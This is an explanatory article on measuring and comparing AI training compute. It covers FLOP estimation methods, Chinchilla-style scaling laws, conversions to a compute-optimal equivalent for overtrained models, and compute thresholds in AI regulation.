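# Comparing AI training runs by compute: scaling laws, efficiency gains, better data and legal thresholds

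## Training compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare models from different years and developers, forecasters extrapolate its growth, and some laws impose duties for models trained with more than a set amount. It is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because two developers can use the same amount of compute and produce models of very different quality. Attempts to correct for this start with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to the resources used to train it.

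### Basic terms

A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. The model trains on text cut into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 16.2 billion words that became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. N usually stands for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens.

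The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. Training a standard model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token, two to predict the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The compute, C, of a run with N parameters and D tokens is therefore roughly 6ND. A small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens needs 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which would take one A100 four or five days at its rated speed.

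Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training is everything the developer does next to shape the model's behaviour, mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper, wrote it as chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic.

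Loss measures how badly a model predicts. If a text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, about 0.69. With a probability of 0.9 the loss would be 0.11, and with 0.01 it would be 4.6. A model's loss is the average over many tokens, usually in text that the developer kept out of training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

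OpenAI tracks its models this way on its internal code, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, or perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5. These figures mean little apart from the text they were measured on, because some text is easier to predict and the average also depends on how the text is split into tokens.

### The form of the law

The scaling law in most common use has three terms:

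L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining. E is the loss floor, which no model could remove. For example, a sentence that begins "She was born in" has many reasonable continuations, so even a perfect predictor would often put most of its probability on wrong ones. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the penalty for limited training, and it shrinks as D grows. These two terms make up the reducible loss.

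Researchers find the five constants by training many models and fitting the formula to their losses. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, obtained

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

from 240 training runs whose results they read off a published chart. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 22%. Neither change touches the other term, so a developer who keeps enlarging a model without adding data gains less and less. The fit pins down some constants better than others. The exponents carry a standard error of 0.02 and the floor one of 0.03, but the error on B is 1,293, more than half the estimate.

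The law describes past runs and is not derived from first principles. Other formulas have also been proposed. *Skaling* (2026) compares the law with a variant that relates model size and data differently. The variant's predictions for runs outside the fitted sample mostly had smaller errors.

### Where the law came from

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, so each doubling of one of these multiplies the loss by a constant factor, provided the other two are not in short supply. For parameters the factor was 0.95. The network's shape had little effect on the loss. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent, which is why a formula can describe the network with N alone. Their power laws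 included no minimum loss, although they noted that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

According to the paper, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher both trained on 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reached a different answer. The team trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split between size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, since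 smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had too little data. Third, they fitted the three-term formula, which the paper introduced. All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The resulting rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

To test this, the team used Gopher's compute budget, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, to train a model a quarter of Gopher's size on more than four times as much data. They called the model Chinchilla, and the scaling law is now known by that name too. The three loss rows in the table are calculated from each model's size and data using the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the results in the last two rows.

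| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Size term of the loss | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data term of the loss | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss, with floor | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) | 7.75 | 7.16 |
| Score on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla has a slightly higher predicted loss from its limited size and a much lower one from its limited data. The overall difference in predicted loss is small in absolute terms but amounts to 14% of the reducible part. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effects of size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that the perplexity gain may be inflated,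 because a training set four times larger is more likely to contain some of the test text, so they put more weight on tests such as MMLU.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from the 2020 advice to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller over the course of a run. Kaplan's team had not matched the schedule to the length of each run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found in experiments that this made little difference to the best split of compute between model size and data. A warm-up phase too long for the small models mattered more. Once the researchers had also tuned the optimizer separately for each model size, their results agreed closely with Chinchilla's.

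Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the Chinchilla paper's fitting program had stopped too early. As a result, the published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the paper's other two methods and with the Chinchilla model itself. The corrected constants imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this ratio also holds despite discrepancies of up to 15% in the original models' parameter counts.

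### The curve of lowest loss

On a chart of every training run, with compute on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical, the lower edge of the points shows the lowest loss anyone has reached with each amount of compute. A run on that edge is compute-optimal, meaning that no other division of the same FLOP between model size and data would have achieved a lower loss.

Under the three-term law, if a developer always picks the best N and D for a compute budget C, both penalty terms shrink in proportion to C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β). With the corrected constants, γ is about 0.18, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. Each further tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by less, and the curve of loss against compute flattens towards the irreducible loss. Forecasters also use this curve in reverse, converting losses into amounts of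 compute so that they can compare unlike runs on one scale.

All of this holds for one recipe, or combination of algorithms and data. A better recipe has its own curve, further to the left. With it, a developer can reach the same loss with less compute, or a lower loss with the same compute. A newsletter post from the research organisation Epoch AI defines progress in AI software in terms of this shift, with capability in place of loss.

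The size of the shift is the efficiency multiplier, which is how many times more compute the older recipe would need to match the newer one. Effective compute is raw compute times this multiplier, always relative to a stated reference recipe. If a run uses 10^25 FLOP and its recipe has a multiplier of 4, its effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

A single multiplier describes the whole shift only if the two curves stay the same distance apart on a logarithmic scale, and often they do not. For example, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the change from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's gave a multiplier of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM (540 billion).

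### Why equal compute gives unequal results

Gopher and Chinchilla differed mainly in how they split their compute between model size and data. A developer may also depart from the best split on purpose. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but this rule ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which is higher per answer for a larger model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers therefore overtrain, choosing a smaller model and training it on far more tokens than the rule recommends. The loss of such a run is above the curve, so its FLOP count suggests a lower loss than the model actually reaches.

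Training runs also differ in their algorithms. A new architecture or optimizer can achieve better performance with the same compute, and Epoch AI estimates that such improvements halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months.

D measures the number of training tokens, not their quality, so a token of spam counts as much as a token from a textbook. Developers have moved from raw web text to text that they filter heavily and partly generate with other models. The Epoch AI newsletter post, which gives its author's view rather than the organisation's, suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers usually call algorithmic progress. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. Five years of improvements of every kind separate the two models, so the comparison doesn't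 show how much of the gain came from data.

Post-training adds capability that pretraining loss does not measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so a count that includes only pretraining misses both the gain and some of the compute that produced it.

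### Why forecasters and lawmakers count compute anyway

FLOP counts leave out a lot, but they appeal to forecasters because training compute has a long and fairly regular history of growth. Heim and Koessler estimate that it has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Forecasters can also estimate the compute of a future run from the number of chips a company is installing and how long it will have them, then use a scaling law to convert that estimate into an expected loss. A benchmark score, by contrast, can be measured only once the model is finished.

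The same property is useful to lawmakers, who may want duties to apply before a model reaches the public. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate and that an outside party, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Evasion is also discouraged because a developer who trains with less compute, and changes nothing else, gets a weaker model.

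Large runs are hard to hide as well. Chips are physical goods that authorities can identify and count, and they come from a supply chain with only a few key bottlenecks, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them, according to an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

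Raw compute is easy to measure, but it is not a good measure of capability, and Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. Training compute also does not always rise from one model to the next. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for the model before it. Heim and Koessler think effective compute would track risk more closely, but it is much harder to measure because, although an outsider can count chips, the multiplier depends on algorithms and data that developers mostly keep secret.

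## Estimating the raw compute of a training run

Few developers publish how many FLOP they used to train their largest models, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. One standard method multiplies the size of the model by the amount of training data, and the other starts from the number of chips and how long they ran.

### Counting operations

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, 2 of the 6 FLOP come from the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, because a chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum.

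The other 4 come from the backward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. At each layer, the chip calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The layer before needs the second result for its own calculation. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Updating the parameters adds little, since it happens only once for each large batch of tokens.

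Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is the same. If a model trains on the same data more than once, D includes the tokens from every pass.

The formula is approximate. Some parameters aren't used in multiplication, such as those in the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. But attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others in the text, needs extra operations that N doesn't account for, and their number grows with the length of the text.

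Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means that every token passes through the whole network. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain a large set of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic on that token, so they add nothing to the count, although they still take up memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

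6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer total parameters. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

### Counting chips and hours

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

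Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. The older guide lists values from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

For example, OpenAI reported that training the large version of ImageGPT, its 2020 image model, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used this format and achieved 30% utilisation, which gives 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

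The same method works with leaked information. According to Transformer, data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so at 30–50% utilisation the run would have used between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, because a hardware estimate usually involves a guess about utilisation.

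### What belongs in the count

Even someone with full access to a developer's records would have to decide which operations to include and how to count them. Chips can work with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and the shorter formats are faster but less exact. According to Epoch AI, the chips that researchers used in 2021 averaged 65 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers and 366 trillion with 16-bit numbers, so a hardware estimate that assumes the wrong format can be wrong by a factor of more than five. If the developer hasn't stated the format, Epoch AI fills in the most likely one. Counting operations avoids this problem but treats an 8-bit multiplication as equal to a 32-bit one, and Epoch AI's database doesn't adjust for this. Some software also counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as a single operation, which halves the total.

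Recomputation can also make estimates differ. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them can take more memory than the chips have, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the compute rises from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The formula 6ND leaves out this repeated work. A hardware estimate may include it, depending on whether the utilisation figure covers every operation the chips performed or only those that training strictly required. When a chip fails and the developer restarts from a saved copy of the model, the lost work is included in the chip-hours but not in 6ND.

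Reinforcement learning needs a different formula, because the model has to write text before it can learn from it. Generating a token takes a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on that token takes another 6. If a model makes four attempts of equal length at a problem and the developer trains it on only the best one, the total compute is 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 FLOP per parameter for each token in that attempt. 6ND would count less than half of this.

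Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, can change the answer far more. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B writes 1 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The compute of the small model depends on how far back the count goes:

| What the count includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| The above, and writing the text | 8.6 × 10^23 |
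| The above, and training Llama 3.1 405B | 3.9 × 10^25 |

The largest figure is about 800 times the smallest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises but does not settle the question of whether to include the larger model's training. Including it accounts for the fact that the small model could not have had this data without the large one, but it also counts the same training run again for every small model that uses the data. Distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a large model's outputs, poses the same problem because the large model must first produce those outputs.

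When a model builds directly on an earlier one, Epoch AI's database includes the base model's training in the total compute. A separate column lists the compute for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Epoch AI leaves fine-tuned models out of some trend analyses because they are less informative about the growth of pretraining.

The compute figure for a model usually covers only its final version and leaves out failed runs and experiments, which can use a lot of compute. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. The FLOP count of a finished model is therefore a poor guide to how much compute its development took. Laws that apply above a training compute threshold need rules for all of these cases.

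### Estimates for undisclosed runs

When a developer reveals neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI can estimate the training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model being estimated, and combines the results from many benchmarks with any other evidence about the developer's resources. To test the method, it holds back some of the scores and checks whether the fitted values still look reasonable.

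This works only if the undisclosed model turned compute into capability about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. A developer with a more efficient training method would get a higher score from the same compute, and the estimate would be too high. To limit this error, Epoch AI compared leading models from 2024 only with models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because it derived the estimates from those scores.

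The database gives each entry one of three confidence labels, which stand for 90% confidence intervals:

| Label | Interval | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer reports the figure, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | The number format is unclear, which could change the result fourfold |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Training time and hardware are themselves estimates |

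The label reflects whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain. GPT-4 is in the speculative group because its estimate depends on second-hand reports about the hardware. A factor of 31 either side of the central value of 2 × 10^25 FLOP gives a range of 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The narrower range calculated above accounts for uncertainty about utilisation and the length of the run, but assumes the leaked chip count is correct.

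Estimates for the largest runs of 2025 also vary widely. Some observers think xAI, the developer of the Grok models, may have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but Transformer calls that claim dubious and cites other estimates closer to 10^26.

Comparisons between models can be more reliable than absolute estimates of their compute. In September 2025 Epoch AI judged that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth had used more, but did not clearly outperform competitors' best models.

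### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In its best-known comparison, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT model had used more than the one before. OpenAI released both models in 2025. The comparison covers the whole final run, including post-training, whereas Transformer describes it as a comparison of pretraining. The two statements are close in practice because most language models until then had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. If GPT-4.5 did too, nearly all of its compute went to pretraining, and GPT-5's pretraining almost certainly used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

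Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a better use of additional compute. From about September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. The factor of ten is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that preparing the experiments and training data would have taken too long while competitors were releasing better models.

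The ranking depends on what the count includes. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025.

When post-training was about 1% of a run's total compute, counting only pretraining missed little. But according to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, compute for this kind of post-training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and 6ND with pretraining tokens would then miss half of the run's compute. Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more than a year, and it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

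### What companies disclose

Companies disclose more about their total computing capacity than about individual training runs. OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, with an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the last figure into the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of more than 1 million H100s at the end of 2025. It allows for a larger error in this estimate because the main evidence is a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors.

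These intervals are much narrower than those for single training runs, but a company's total capacity sets only an upper limit on any one run. At 40% utilisation, 1.74 million H100s could perform about 10^28 8-bit operations in 90 days, several hundred times the estimate for GPT-4. No company would use all its chips for one run, because it also needs them to serve customers and run experiments. Financial reports give a rough idea of how companies divide their compute among these uses. From figures in the press, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

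In September 2026 Anthropic began to report how it divides its research compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. About 6% of its research compute went to safety work in a sample week, which Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) dates to 13–20 July. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. Anthropic considers both figures conservative because when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work, according to Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter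 of work*.

Percentages like these show a company's priorities, but nobody can use them to calculate how many FLOP went into training a particular model. Outside checks may become possible, because Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data to monitor such measures.

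## Converting a run into its compute-optimal equivalent

To compare overtrained and compute-optimal runs on the same scale, forecasters calculate each run's compute-optimal equivalent, which is the compute that a compute-optimal run with the same recipe would need to reach the same loss. They first fit a scaling law to a set of training runs. Then they measure the run's loss or predict it by putting its N and D into the law. Finally, they use the law to find the least compute that would reach that loss.

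Hoffmann and colleagues show the same idea on a chart of model size against compute. Runs with equal predicted loss lie on the same contour, and the compute-optimal run is the point on that contour with the fewest FLOP. Converting a run means moving along the contour from the actual run to that point.

### Deriving the curve

The task is to choose N and D so that A/N^α + B/D^β is as small as possible while 6ND stays equal to the budget C. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and cuts the tokens by 1%, which leaves the compute unchanged. The size term falls by about α% of its value and the data term rises by about β% of its value. If the fall is greater than the rise, the larger model is better, and if it is smaller, the developer should go the other way. At the best split the two changes cancel:

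αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The size term, A/N^α, therefore shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). At the optimum the data term is always α/β times the size term, so it shrinks at the same rate, and the two add up to a single power law:

L = E + K × C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β) and K = A × (1 + α/β) × G^(−α) × 6^γ

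Turned round, this gives the compute-optimal equivalent of any run with loss L:

C = (K/(L − E))^(1/γ)

### An 8-billion-parameter model

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B, takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, at 1,875 tokens per parameter. The more exact constants of Besiroglu and colleagues are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which give a γ of 0.178 and a K of about 2,710.

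The size term is 482.01/(8 × 10^9)^0.3478 = 0.173, and the data term is 2085.43/(1.5 × 10^13)^0.3658 = 0.032. They add up to a reducible loss of 0.205. The compute-optimal equivalent is (2,710/0.205)^5.61, or about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The run used 5.5 times as much. A developer could reach the same predicted loss by training a 34-billion-parameter model on about 645 billion tokens.

Most of the remaining loss comes from the model's limited size, and more data can't reduce that part. Under this law, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited tokens would match only a compute-optimal run of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

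The table applies the same calculation to other ways of spending 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute-optimal equivalent (FLOP) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 billion | 1.5 trillion | 20 | 7.2 × 10^23 | None |
| 35 billion | 3.5 trillion | 100 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 times |
| 14 billion | 8.8 trillion | 640 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.9 times |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 5.5 times |
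| 3.5 billion | 35 trillion | 10,000 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 19 times |

Moderate overtraining wastes little compute, because the loss is nearly flat around the best split between parameters and tokens. A run at 100 tokens per parameter, five times the usual 20, reaches the same loss as a compute-optimal run that uses about a fifth less compute.

The extra training compute may still be worthwhile because a smaller model takes less compute to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) extended the optimization to include the compute used to run the finished model, which is about 2 FLOP per parameter for each input or output token. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model uses about 5 × 10^10 fewer FLOP per token than the 34-billion-parameter one, so it would make up for its extra training compute after processing about 11 trillion tokens.

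### Whether the law holds for overtrained models

This example's model size is within the range of the runs used to fit the constants, but its token count, compute and ratio of tokens to parameters are far above it. According to *Skaling*, the Chinchilla measurements that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered stop at 318 billion tokens and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The example has 47 times as many tokens and 55 times as much compute. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest ratio of tokens to parameters in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments was 341. The example's ratio is 5.5 times that.

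The conversion also magnifies errors in loss. Because 1/γ is about 5.6, a 1% error in the reducible loss changes the compute-optimal equivalent by about 6%.

*Cerebras-GPT* (2023) gave early evidence that overtrained models follow a regular pattern. The chip company Cerebras trained this family of models at 20 tokens per parameter and compared it with other public models. Each model's distance from the compute-optimal curve appeared to depend predictably on its tokens per parameter.

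Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, training 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. On a logarithmic chart of reducible loss against compute, the runs at each token-to-parameter ratio fell on a straight line, and the lines were nearly parallel. The three-term law predicts parallel lines when α and β are equal. The reduction for overtraining then depends only on the ratio, whatever the size of the run.

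Gadre and colleagues then fitted the law to small runs, one of them overtrained, and predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. Training that model took 300 times as much compute as all the small runs together. The prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss. That is a good result, but in the 8-billion-parameter example a 0.7% error in the total loss would be 7% of the reducible loss, enough to change the equivalent by a factor of 1.5. They also fitted their own constants, so the experiment supports the form of the law but not the Chinchilla constants.

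Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, in one case on 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling throughout. But when they fitted the scaling law only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it predicted too much improvement from additional data at the extreme ratios. No version of the fit described the longest runs of the smallest model well.

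If the Chinchilla constants have the same fault, the real loss of the 8-billion-parameter model is higher than the law predicts, and its compute-optimal equivalent is lower. For example, doubling the data term from 0.032 to 0.063 would cut the equivalent to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of the raw compute.

The cause may be that the law adds the penalties for limited size and limited data separately. *Skaling* proposes raising the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding the floor:

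L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is below 1, extra data helps a large model more than a small one. On Farseer, a public set of about 400 runs, the additive law was off by an average of 2.0% and the new form by 0.9% when predicting runs with more data than those in the fit. An error of 2% in the total loss would change the 8-billion-parameter result by a factor of about three. But on the original Chinchilla data the two forms did about equally well, with errors of 0.6% and 0.5%, so it isn't clear how much of this applies to the example.

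Measuring the loss avoids the extrapolation to 15 trillion tokens but makes the result depend on the floor E. When the law supplies the loss, E cancels out because it is in both the run's loss and the curve. With a measured loss, a shift in E of one standard error, 0.03, would change the equivalent more than twofold if the other constants stayed fixed.

### Why published fits disagree

The choice of fit can matter as much as any of this. The constants printed in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Using these constants, the compute-optimal equivalent of the same model is 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, half the raw compute.

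| Constants | Compute-optimal equivalent (FLOP) | Reduction | Best tokens per parameter at that compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.3 × 10^23 | 5.5 times | 19 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.5 times | 56 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 3.6 × 10^23 | 2.0 times | 89 |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 8 × 10^22 | About 9 times | 2 |

The first three rows describe essentially the same experiments. With the printed constants, the data term shrinks more slowly as tokens increase, so the best split uses more data, and 15 trillion tokens look less excessive. Rounding causes some of the difference. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise constants in comments in the paper's source files, where β is 0.2849. Rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a run on 100 billion tokens. The rest of the difference arose because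 the fitting program stopped too early.

The first row is more reliable than the next two because it fits the recovered data better. The last row is based on different models and data, and the paper gives its constants to only two digits. It also implies a best ratio of about 2 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with most other work, so its ninefold reduction deserves little weight. Under all four fits, the raw figure overstates what the run achieved by between two and ten times.

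The older disagreement between Kaplan's team and Hoffmann's came largely from what each team counted. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), by Pearce and Song, examines the effect of Kaplan's team leaving out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla law to simulate 20 models as small as Kaplan's, then left out the embedding parameters too. The best model size then grew with compute at an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73, although the Chinchilla law's exponent is about 0.5.

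Alongside the warm-up and tuning problems, *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* identifies a similar omission in the compute count. The count leaves out the last layer, which produces a probability for every possible next token and accounts for much of the arithmetic in a small model. Both omissions matter less as models grow, so they distort the trend across model sizes even though they barely affect large models.

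Another cause is the choice of which models to train. Many teams fit their laws to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters. Suppose every run has D = 20N and the two exponents are equal. The reducible loss is then

A/N^α + B/(20N)^α = (A + B/20^α)/N^α

so the runs determine only the sum A + B/20^α. A large A with a small B fits them exactly as well as the reverse, but the two versions give different answers for a model with 1,875 tokens per parameter. When the exponents are merely close, as they usually are, the data can separate A from B only very weakly.

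A scaling law fitted to runs at a single ratio of data to model size can forecast larger runs at that ratio, but it can't be used to convert an overtrained run. This follows from a proof by Kricheli and colleagues that covers four types of scaling law. They tested it by training about 1,900 small models. In 97% of comparisons, laws fitted to varied combinations of size and data predicted new runs better than laws fitted to fixed ratios. The models had at most 77 million parameters, but the proof doesn't depend on size. They also checked 24 published experimental designs for enough variety, and 13 failed, though Hoffmann and colleagues' design passed.

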